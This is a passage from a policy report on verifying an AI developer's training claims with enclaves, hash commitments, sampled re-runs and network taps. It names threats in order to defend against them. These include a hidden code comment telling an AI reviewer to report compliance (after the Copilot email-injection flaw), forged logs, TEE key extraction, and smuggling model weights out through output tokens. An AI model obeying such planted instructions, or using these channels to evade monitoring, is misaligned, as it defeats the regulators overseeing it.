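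Ashdown could exploit this by showing its code in disconnected fragments, but the inspectors would have trouble understanding them too. Hiding the numbers is usually a better compromise. A tool could replace every value in the reward code with a label, so an inspector could see that the grader subtracts a penalty without learning its size. The inspector could still ask to see a value that matters to a claim, such as the maximum number of steps. The inspectors would compare a few randomly chosen lines with the original to check that the tool hides only numbers.

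Repeated visits to a file also need limits. An inspector who memorises ten lines a day and writes them down every evening will have 150 lines after three working weeks. The regulator could allow one session with each of the most sensitive files and require a reason for a second.

An AI reviewer could go further, since Ashdown could erase its memory of what it had read. In 2024, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues proposed using AI agents that can forget in markets for information, where buyers can't judge a secret without seeing it. A buyer's agent reads the information first and forgets it if the buyer declines to pay. For Ashdown's inspection, the regulator would bring an open-weight model on a drive and install it on an isolated machine. The model would read the whole recipe and answer questions about the four claims. Reading files doesn't change a model's weights, so Ashdown would have to erase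 only the working memory, temporary files and logs. To be safe, it could keep the drives until the time for appeals had passed and then destroy them.

The wipe doesn't protect anything the reviewer has already put in its answers. If the reviewer can answer each of the four claims only with "supported", "contradicted" or "unclear", there are 81 possible reports, and none can contain much of a recipe. A free-form report of 500 words could contain all the main training settings. The inspectors will want more than one-word answers, so a good compromise is to let the reviewer also list the files and lines that a person should read, with a limit on the length of the list.

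The reviewer can also make mistakes, or Ashdown can trick it. Hurel and colleagues describe a flaw found in 2025 that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. Ashdown could likewise hide a comment in its code telling the reviewer to report that everything complies. The regulator could remove comments before the review, use two models from different developers, and plant some violations to see whether the models find them. The regulator would also need assurance that Ashdown hadn't altered the reviewer or its answers, since the machine is in Ashdown's building.

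These reviewers would be most useful for going through the records that no inspector has time to read. They could reduce a million lines to a few hundred for the engineers to examine. It would be premature to rely on one for the verdict until it has done well on tests with planted violations. Even then, Ashdown would be entitled to have a person examine any adverse finding.

### The closing record

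Chemical weapons inspectors meet their hosts within 24 hours of finishing an inspection. They hand over their preliminary findings in writing, with a list of the samples, copies and other material they will take away. The team leader signs the document, and a representative of the host countersigns it to show only that the host has taken note of the contents.

AI evaluators have started to publish comparable statements about the conditions of their work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the top that it is based solely on the company's internal report. Without that statement, a reader might assume that the reviewers had investigated the company's systems themselves. The review also states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

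METR had more access for a later assessment but could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence the evaluators could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

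Ashdown's closing record can be more complete because it stays confidential. It should contain:

1. The fingerprint of the frozen records and the numbers that produced the random sample.
2. Every file opened, by whom and for how long.
3. Every request for access, with Ashdown's answer and any alternative evidence it offered.
4. The checks that tied the files to training jobs, including those that failed.
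5. Any question that the inspectors couldn't resolve.
6. Every notebook, printout and copy, with its location and the date for its return or destruction.

Ashdown should have two days to correct factual errors in the record and add its objections, but not to delete anything. If Ashdown won't countersign, the neutral reviewer can witness that Ashdown received the record, so that it can't delay the verdict by refusing to sign.

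## Running the check inside a secure enclave

Ashdown could alter the program that searches its records, or the program's answer, if the program ran on Ashdown's own computer, and the regulator could copy the recipe if it ran on the regulator's. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. Ashdown could load its records into one, the regulator's program could search them there, and only the answer would leave the enclave.

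### How an enclave protects data

Whoever runs an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. In an enclave, the processor blocks all outside software, including the host's operating system, from the protected memory. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that newer ones hold a whole virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, so they can run ordinary programs.

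Besides shutting out other software, the processor encrypts everything it sends to the server's memory chips, because they are separate from the processor and someone could read them directly. It makes a new key each time the enclave starts, stores the key internally and destroys it when the enclave stops. With the H100, NVIDIA added similar protection to its GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

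The regulator also needs to know which program is running inside the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how the hardware can show this. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate each chip's key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. The chip then signs the fingerprints, producing a report called an attestation. Anyone can check that the attestation came from a genuine chip.

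A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. The software in the enclave should therefore have a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical file with the same fingerprint. Huawei's centre in Banbury lacked this assurance. The lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in code, are closed, so both sides have to trust the chip maker for those.

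### The check, step by step

For Ashdown, a check would go like this:

1. The regulator writes the checking program, using invented records in the same format as the real ones. Ashdown reviews the program. Both sides build it from the source code and note its fingerprint.
2. A host starts the enclave. In the design in *Double Blind Evals*, the host can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
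3. Ashdown and the regulator each send the enclave a new random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the fingerprints and a public key that the enclave has just created. The random number proves that the report is new. The public key lets each side encrypt files that only this enclave can open.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expected. Ashdown sends nothing unless they all match.
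5. Ashdown sends its encrypted records. The program compares them with the cryptographic commitment that Ashdown made before the inspection.
6. The program runs and releases only the agreed answer, with a signature from the enclave. The enclave then shuts down and its memory becomes unreadable.

Sometimes one side doesn't want the other to read all of its code. The regulator, for example, may want to hide how it recognises disguised tool calls. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The hidden code could still put secrets in the answer, so Ashdown should also insist on an answer with a fixed format and very few possible values.

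### What the pilots tested

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with data its users aren't allowed to see, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they believe it was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. Neither side risked anything valuable, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential questions.

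The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Approval would take much longer for Ashdown, because the regulator's program would be more complicated and both sides would want their lawyers to review the terms.

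The outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture. This was harmless because GPT-2 is public, but Ashdown wants to keep its own architecture secret. The pilot's organisers also warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal proprietary information, a problem they left for later research.

Two evaluations in 2026 protected both a proprietary model's weights and the prompts used to test it. Google DeepMind announced them on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts, meant to elicit content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first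 double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. The main purpose was to keep the prompts out of future training data, where they would inflate the model's scores.

Google owned both the model and the cloud service that hosted the enclave, so the evaluators were hiding their prompts from the company whose machines held them. Ashdown's regulator would be in a similar position if it ran a secret detection program in Ashdown's building.

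The 2024 pilot and the Gemini evaluations tested how a model behaves. None examined training code, data or logs, and a model that had gone through agentic reinforcement learning could get the same score as one that hadn't. They show that two organisations can agree on a program and run it without showing each other their files. The US government's testing centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, but NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes that agreement, like the earlier work, as covering model evaluations.

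### Enclaves that watch the training

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ties a test result to a particular model. An enclave takes fingerprints of the model, the audit program and the test data, runs the audit, and publishes a signed statement linking the fingerprints to the result. Someone who later uses the model in another enclave can confirm that it is the audited model. This would help with Ashdown's fourth claim, because a bank could check that its contract reader is the one the regulator inspected. But the method starts with a finished model, so it can't show how Ashdown trained it.

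*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) runs the training itself inside the enclave. The enclave takes fingerprints of the data, the settings, the architecture and the finished model, and the chip signs them along with a fingerprint of the training software. The inspector learns that this software turned those inputs into that model, without seeing the inputs.

Large datasets don't fit in an enclave's memory, so the training program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. A dishonest developer could swap some records after the enclave had taken a fingerprint of the whole file. PAL\*M avoids this by measuring each record as the program reads it, and combining the results into

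F = ∏ h(dᵢ ‖ i) mod q

Here dᵢ is record number i, h turns the record and its number into a large number, and q is a large prime. If the program reads a record three times, that record appears three times in the product. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so shuffling the data doesn't change F, but replacing or dropping a record does. Including the record's number detects when the disk returns record 12 in place of record 7.

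The inspector still needs someone trustworthy to say what a dataset's fingerprint stands for. PAL\*M can help because it also attests to statistics about a dataset. An agreed program could count the tool logs in Ashdown's training data and link the count to the same fingerprint. PAL\*M defines what to measure in pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, but not in reinforcement learning, so someone would have to write code that measures rewarded episodes. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave training across many machines for future work.

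A developer with older GPUs could use a mixed design. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for certifying differentially private training, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. Developers have a reason to cheat because the noise makes the model worse. An enclave on an ordinary processor holds the model, generates the noise and updates the weights. Unprotected GPUs do the heavy calculations, and the enclave repeats a random sample of them to check the results.

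The enclave has to tolerate small differences, because chips don't produce exactly the same numbers even when the developer is honest. A dishonest developer could hide small changes within that tolerance, so the enclave also keeps a running total of the differences it finds. In tests by Ge and colleagues, cheating on fewer than 50 steps gained the developer little or nothing. That is encouraging for privacy rules, but the tests covered only attempts to avoid the noise, and 50 steps of agentic training might teach a model more.

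### What the protection costs

A secure enclave can use several GPUs at once on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which encrypt the traffic between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) reports measurements from eight protected B200s working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a survey, reports that each enclave is limited to one GPU, which would make enclaves nearly useless for training large models. But the survey relies on an earlier paper and discusses the older H100, so this limit is out of date for anyone with Blackwell chips.

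Ashdown's 4,000 GPUs would fill 500 machines, at eight per machine. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure jobs that run across several machines, but they explain why those would be harder to protect. Network equipment can normally read a GPU's memory directly. The protection blocks that route, so data has to take a slower one through the processor.

Within one machine, most of the cost comes from communication. Each command that the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in an enclave. One model needed about 185 commands for each step of its output, which adds

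185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes nearly all of this delay. Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 30 to 40 per cent with poorly configured software but only 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software. Training costs more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results.

| Work | Hardware | Extra time or cost | Compared with |
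|---|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts, well configured (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | About 3% | The same machine, unprotected |
| Training with 16-bit numbers (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 10–13% | The same machine, unprotected |
| Training with 8-bit numbers (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 24% | The same machine, unprotected |
| Measuring GPT-2's training (PAL\*M) | 1 H100 | 0.014–5.61% | The same training, already in an enclave |
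| Checking private training on ordinary GPUs (Ge and colleagues) | Processor enclave and unprotected GPUs | 4.4–14.9% | The same training without checks |
| Private training entirely in a processor enclave (Ge and colleagues) | Processor enclave | 8.0–9.2 times | Private training on GPUs |
| Auditing a finished model (Schnabl and colleagues) | Processor enclave | 2.2 times | The same processor type, unprotected |

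PAL\*M's percentages leave out the cost of the enclave itself, so a developer would have to add them to figures like Asad and Grunseid's.

Schnabl and colleagues report that processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an unprotected processor and $0.12 on a GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They say in their summary that their method costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but that figure compares the GPU with the unprotected processor. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU, so a GPU enclave should greatly reduce it.

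If Ashdown repeated its $24 million run in enclaves and the 10 to 13 per cent overhead held, protection would add $2.4 million to $3.1 million and 10 to 13 days. The cost could be higher because data would take a slower route between machines. A program that only reads records is much cheaper to protect because it doesn't train anything, so an enclave on one ordinary server might be enough.

### How an enclave can fail

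The guarantee depends on trusting the chip maker. *Double Blind Evals* assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against the user. A maker could certify a false key, and nobody outside the company can fully inspect its designs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to work out how NVIDIA's GPU protection works. Much of the system is secret, so they had to intercept messages between its parts and compare what they found with patents. An NVIDIA talk and the company's patents were inconsistent about which component performs attestation.

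For a domestic inspection, trusting the chipmaker is reasonable, because helping one customer cheat would put NVIDIA's whole business at risk. China would have more reason to worry about an enclave from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, since all three are American and Washington might pressure them. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves to govern AI. Some methods of re-running training need no trusted chip and would suit rival states better.

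Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to break the enclave without the maker's help. In October 2025, researchers published the TEE.fail attack. With less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory, they recovered attestation keys from up-to-date Intel systems and could then sign reports that looked genuine. On AMD systems, they recovered signing keys from software running inside the enclave. They also showed that forged reports could defeat NVIDIA's protection, which works together with the processor's. Another team had recently built a $50 device that broke enclaves on machines with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD don't design their enclaves to stop this kind of physical attack.

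If Ashdown hosted the machine and stole its key, it could run an altered checker on an ordinary computer and sign a false pass. If the regulator hosted the machine, it might be able to read the recipe. So neither should host it. A neutral data centre could buy the server from ordinary stock, lock it in a cabinet with seals from both parties, and film the cabinet until the check is over. Both parties would still have to trust the data centre, but it has less to gain from cheating than either of them.

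Using two makes of enclave is another possible safeguard, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it makes the recipe easier to steal. Suppose a dishonest host has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each make, independently of the other, and the regulator accepts a pass only if both enclaves agree. The host must break both to forge a pass, so its chance of doing that falls from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. It has to break only one to steal the recipe, so its chance of doing that rises from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent. Two makes are worth using for Ashdown's episode counts, which would save a competitor almost nothing, but its data filters should go into only one.

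Information can also leak through side channels, which are harder to see. Encryption hides the contents of memory, but the host can still watch which parts of memory the program uses and when. If the checker stopped at the first violation, the host could infer from a short running time that the violation came early in the records. If the checker examined suspicious episodes more slowly, Ashdown might work out what the regulator considers suspicious. The program should therefore read every record in a fixed order, do the same amount of work on each, and release its answer at a set time. NVIDIA also disables some detailed timing and profiling tools in protected mode, which makes both spying and diagnosing faults harder.

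Researchers also keep finding software flaws in enclaves. Makers fix many of them with updates, though an update can't recover a secret that someone has already taken. An attestation includes the version of the chip's built-in code, so the regulator can refuse to use a machine that lacks the latest fixes.

The checker's code can leak secrets even if the enclave works perfectly. The code must match the format of Ashdown's reward logs, so if it looks for fields called "missed-clause penalty" and "second grader score", everyone who reviews it learns something about the reward design. To avoid this, Ashdown could write a converter that turns its logs into a standard format and black out the converter's code. The list of permitted functions would stop the converter from sending data out but not from deleting tool calls, so an inspector should read the converter in Ashdown's reading room and note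 its fingerprint before it goes into the enclave.

### A checker for Ashdown's second and third claims

Ashdown's second claim is that no job used multi-step tool-use episodes. Its third is that every rewarded episode was one response with no outside action. The checker needs the job register, the code and data that each job used, the reward logs, the records of the cluster's connections to other systems, and the cluster's token counters. It would work like this:

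1. Compare every file with Ashdown's commitment, and stop if one is missing or different.
2. For every job, count the episodes that have more than one step and a tool call. Include calls that a simulator or the model itself answered.
3. For every rewarded episode i, count the model's responses, Tᵢ, and its outside actions, Aᵢ. Treat prompts that continue one another as steps of a single task.
4. Search the training code and graders for loops that let a model act more than once, and for calls to outside programs.
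5. Compare the number of tokens in the logs with the cluster's counters, and the logged actions with the connection records.
6. Release "supported", "contradicted" or "unclear" for each claim. Keep the numbers of any suspicious records in an encrypted file that inspectors can open only in the reading room.

The logs support the third claim if Tᵢ = 1 and Aᵢ = 0 for every episode. The code search is less reliable, because a developer can disguise what code does. The regulator should use it to choose files for an engineer to read, and if it flags anything, the answer should be "unclear" until the engineer has looked. The regulator should also test the program on invented records with planted violations before using it on Ashdown's.

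The checker would miss logs that were false from the start. Suppose Ashdown trained its model on ten-step tasks, but its logging code recorded each step as a separate episode with an unrelated task number. The code also rewrote each prompt to remove any resemblance to the previous step, and replaced tool outputs with ordinary text of the same length. If the tools ran on the same machine as the model, the connection records would show no tool calls. Every Tᵢ would be 1, every Aᵢ would be 0, and the token counts would agree. The files would match the commitment because Ashdown had committed to the false versions. If Ashdown also showed the regulator a clean copy of the training code, the enclave would sign "supported" for both claims.

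The attestation would be genuine. It would prove that the agreed program had read those files and given that answer, but not that the files described the real training. The checker would also miss a job that Ashdown had run on undeclared machines and left out of the register.

Ashdown could train its next model in enclaves, using regulator-approved logging code that records each episode as it happens. That wouldn't help with the model it sells now, because an enclave can't attest to training that took place outside it.

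## Checking committed records by re-running samples

An inspector who re-runs some of the training has a good chance of catching false logs that an enclave would approve. For example, if Ashdown recorded ten-step tasks as one-response episodes, training on those episodes from one saved checkpoint won't produce the next.

Proof-of-learning was an early version of this check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted it for governments that want to enforce rules on AI training without seeing the developer's secrets. During training, the developer gives the inspector only cryptographic commitments. Later, the inspector picks random segments of the run, and the developer takes their records to an isolated facility that both sides accept. The facility re-runs the segments and reports whether the results match the records. Shavit says an inspector could use this method to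 establish, among other things, the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning, which is close to what Ashdown's regulator needs.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, but the slightest change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If Ashdown sends a checkpoint's hash on the day it saves the checkpoint, it can't substitute a different checkpoint later.

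A hash doesn't hide a file whose contents someone can guess. If Ashdown hashed its learning rate alone, the inspector could hash every plausible value until one matched. Ashdown should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal that number only if it has to open the record.

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose Ashdown has four records, R₁ to R₄. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs:

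h₁ = H(R₁), h₂ = H(R₂), h₃ = H(R₃), h₄ = H(R₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Ashdown sends only the root. If the inspector asks for R₃, Ashdown takes R₃, h₄ and h₁₂ to the facility. The facility hashes R₃, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the answer with the root. Any change to R₃ would give a different root, and the other three records stay secret. Opening one record out of a million takes 20 extra hashes.

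Ashdown should send a new root every hour or so. If it sent one root at the end, it would have the whole run to prepare a false history. The model it sells now has this problem because nobody asked for commitments while Ashdown was training it. Ashdown can still commit to its surviving checkpoints, but a match would be weaker evidence.

### How many segments to re-run

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

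1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of segments are false, an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are false, that chance falls to 26 per cent, and the inspector must check about 3,000 segments to bring it back to 95 per cent.

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so the cost depends on how finely Ashdown divides its records. With 10,000 segments, each one takes 960 chip-hours to repeat. Three hundred checks would use 288,000 chip-hours, which would cost $720,000 and take a 500-chip facility 24 days. With 100,000 segments, the same money would cover 3,000 checks, but Ashdown would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. Assuming a terabyte each, they would fill 100 petabytes instead of 10.

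The formula assumes that Ashdown committed to its records before anyone chose the segments, and that it couldn't predict the choice. It also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of catching a 1 per cent violation.

The inspector should draw a separate sample from each training stage, because a sample from the whole run would consist mostly of pretraining segments, while the rule is about reinforcement learning. Suppose the reinforcement learning stage has 200 of the run's 10,000 segments, and 20 of those 200 are false. Checking 300 segments from across the whole run would have a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment, but checking only 30 from the reinforcement learning stage would have a 96 per cent chance.

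### Forgeries that pass a random check

Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could splice records from different runs. Ashdown could show an honest record of its pretraining, jump to weights that came from forbidden agentic training, and continue honestly from there. Only the segment containing the jump would be false, and an inspector who checked 300 of 10,000 segments would have a 3 per cent chance of picking it.

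The inspector therefore also needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. In one test, the inspector looks for an unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints. In another, the inspector checks whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it has just seen, as models normally do. Neither test is certain to work here, because a short period of reinforcement learning may change the weights only slightly. The inspector should always re-run the points where one stage or job passes its weights to the next, because a random sample could miss them.

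Ashdown could also cheat by labeling a program as training code when it only copies finished weights out of a data file. A re-run would match perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the developer to divide its code into standard parts, so that the facility can replace some of them with its own. For example, the inspector could supply the part that calculates the gradient, which determines how each weight should change.

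Reinforcement learning is harder to check than pretraining. Before pretraining, Ashdown can commit to its data and the order in which the model will see it, so it can't choose data afterwards to fit a false history. Shavit found no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it learns. Ashdown could at least commit in advance to the tasks, the grader and the random numbers used to pick each word of the model's responses. The facility would then load a checkpoint, run it on the same tasks, score the responses and update the weights. This is fairly simple if every task takes one response. If the model used outside tools, the facility would also need copies of those tools as they were during training.

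Nobody has proved that these tests stop a determined developer from forging a record. Shavit left this as an open problem, and Baker and colleagues say new attacks remain possible.

### The box problem in warhead inspection

Whoever controls the facility might steal the recipe or fake the result. Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same difficulty. The radiation from a closed container can show whether it holds a real warhead, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the design. An information barrier takes the measurement, analyses it out of sight and shows the inspector only pass or fail. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes two such barriers. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS analyses a compressed version of the measurement on custom hardware.

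Both sides have to trust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurement for the inspector to collect, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to pass a fake warhead. Designing the box together helps only if each side can confirm that the one in the room matches the design, which may be impossible with modern chips. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Because the layout was unchanged, even an electron microscope would have trouble showing the difference.

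One answer is to use very simple electronics. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described a warhead detector built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. The chip's designers are unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. However, the 6502 is not powerful enough to re-run Ashdown's training.

### A facility that both sides accept

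Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of it. The inspector would supply, guard and operate the chips so that the developer can't rig the result. The developer, or someone it trusts, would control the room around them, blocking radio signals and outside cables, watching what appears on the screens, and searching people for storage devices as they leave.

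For a pretraining segment, Ashdown would bring the code, the settings, the starting weights and the filtered data. It could leave behind the data filters and the failed experiments, which are two of its most valuable secrets. For a reward segment, it would also have to bring the tasks and the grader. The inspector's operators would work close to all of this material, so Ashdown would still depend on the searches and the screen checks.

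This arrangement works less well between rival states. The inspecting state may not make chips like the ones the developer used, and it may suspect hidden flaws in any it buys. Imitating the developer's chips in software would be slow. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at around 10,000-fold.

Cankaya's design doesn't require any chip that both sides trust. Three small clusters sit in a sealed area inside the developer's data centre. The developer trusts one, the inspector trusts another and a third party trusts the last. All three receive the same records, and nothing leaves the area unless their verdicts agree. Each cluster can use fast commercial chips that its owner doesn't fully trust, because a small, simple device manages them. The device gives the chips the starting point of a calculation but withholds the developer's claimed result, so a sabotaged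 chip can't easily return a false result that matches it. The device then compares the two results itself.

The inspector's cluster still handles Ashdown's records in readable form, and it could leak them through deliberate mistakes. If it gives a wrong verdict, the clusters disagree and no result comes out, and the inspector learns one bit from the missing result. Three hundred bits could encode 37 characters, enough for a learning rate and a few other settings. Cankaya proposes limiting such faults and investigating if they exceed the limit. The developer's own equipment also re-sends every outgoing message on a batched or random schedule, so the inspector can't learn anything from the timing.

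### Tying the records to the cluster

The inspector also needs to know that the committed records describe what the chips did. In Shavit's proposal, software built into each AI chip saves part of the model's weights at random moments. The weights go into the developer's own storage, and the inspector gets only their hash. Later the developer has to produce a training record that explains each hash. Because the method depends on the built-in software, inspectors would have to examine a sample of chips for tampering, and the developer has to trust that the software contains no back door.

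A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without relying on the AI chips. Baker and colleagues consider placing taps between servers or even between individual chips. One tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only samples or process the data as it passed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the taps where the data centre connects to the outside world. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes. A passive optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends, so the developer can recalculate each hash and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap also overwrites parts of network messages that could hide a signal, using random numbers that both sides help to generate. The developer keeps the traffic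 and opens only the portions that the inspector challenges.

For Ashdown, these taps would record any tool call that left the building during training. They would miss calls to tools running inside the building. They would also miss most of the training, because the chips exchange their calculations over internal cables.

### Spot-checking proprietary fine-tuning

AFTUNE, the most developed of the 2026 schemes, solves a narrower problem. A company that pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a secret model can't see the weights, so it can't tell whether the provider did the work. AFTUNE lets the customer check samples of the work (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, *Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026).

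The method divides training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few consecutive steps. The provider saves and hashes the values that enter and leave each block. After training, the customer chooses some blocks, and a secure enclave at the provider's site recalculates them and compares the results with the provider's records. Only the outcome of that comparison leaves the enclave. An ordinary enclave can do this because it never has to hold the whole model.

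Recording the values lengthened training by 11 to 28 per cent on a model with 14 billion parameters and by 18 to 36 per cent on one with 8 billion. Larger blocks slowed training less. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the saved values took up at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need about 87 terabytes.

Jin and colleagues calculated how often the customer would catch different kinds of cheating:

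| What the provider does | Blocks the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights | 50% of all blocks | 50% |

An inspector who knows what kind of cheating to look for can therefore catch more of it while checking fewer blocks. The cheating in the last row is harder to catch, because the provider can make the change at a single step and leave almost every block accurately recorded.

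AFTUNE would need changes before Ashdown could use it. It hides only the model's weights, because the customer supplies the data and settings. Ashdown would want to hide the data and settings too, and someone would have to extend the scheme to reinforcement learning.

### Rounding errors and the cost of removing them

Re-runs don't always match the record exactly, even when nobody has cheated. Computers round their results, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thousands of chips may add numbers in whatever order the numbers arrive, and the differences grow as training continues.

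The facility can accept a near match. If W is the recorded checkpoint and W′ the one from the re-run, it checks that

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where the left side measures the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is the agreed tolerance. In Jin and colleagues' tests of training, harmful changes to the weights were far larger than the rounding errors, so a cheater couldn't hide them within the tolerance. When they checked the model's answers using a common 16-bit number format, however, some attacks were small enough to pass. Using 32-bit numbers solved that problem.

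The alternative is deterministic training, which fixes the order of the calculations so that a re-run gives identical results. Cankaya and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V4, whose developers published deterministic code with "supposedly minimal" overhead, but they give no figure. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab measured how much slower a finished model runs when its answers are made consistent, and its improved method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Generating answers is a large part of reinforcement learning, but the test didn't cover the updates to the weights. Ashdown would have to measure the slowdown in its own training, where each 1 per cent would add $240,000 to the cost.

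A mismatch can also come from a software bug or a faulty chip. Cankaya warns that cheaters will blame malfunctions if they can, and that an agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. The facility could repeat a failed segment on different machines, then let Ashdown correct any wrong settings in the record. If the mismatch remained, the inspectors could open and read that segment.

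### Runs that never enter the record

A faithful record of one run does not rule out a hidden one. An unbroken chain of checkpoints from random starting weights to the deployed model shows that no hidden run directly altered that model's weights. But Ashdown could still train a forbidden agent elsewhere and use it to write examples for the declared run, or sell it separately.

Taps help only at sites that have them. They make it harder to get a hidden job's results out of the building, but they don't stop the job itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token its models send to customers. At that rate, a developer with 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Ashdown, with 4,000 chips, would need about 116 days. However, a developer can sometimes store the effect of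 fine-tuning in a small add-on file, and Ashdown could send a 100-megabyte file in about 17 minutes.

Memory wiping would make it harder to keep a hidden model on the machines between declared jobs. The inspector's equipment fills a machine's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns the correct data fast enough, its memory has no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives.

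Compute accounting could reveal a large hidden job, but its estimates are too rough to reveal a small one. Baker and colleagues note that chips can run at from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their theoretical speed. Suppose Ashdown says its chips averaged 40 per cent when they actually averaged 48 per cent. The declared run would then have needed only 8 million of the 9.6 million chip-hours, leaving 1.6 million for a hidden job.

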